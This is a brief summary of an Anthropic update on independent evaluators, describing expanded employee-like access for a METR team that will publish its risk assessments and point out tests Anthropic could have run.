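Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team more access, similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. With that access, METR could look for tests that Anthropic could have run but didn't, and tell readers about them even when the details have to stay secret.
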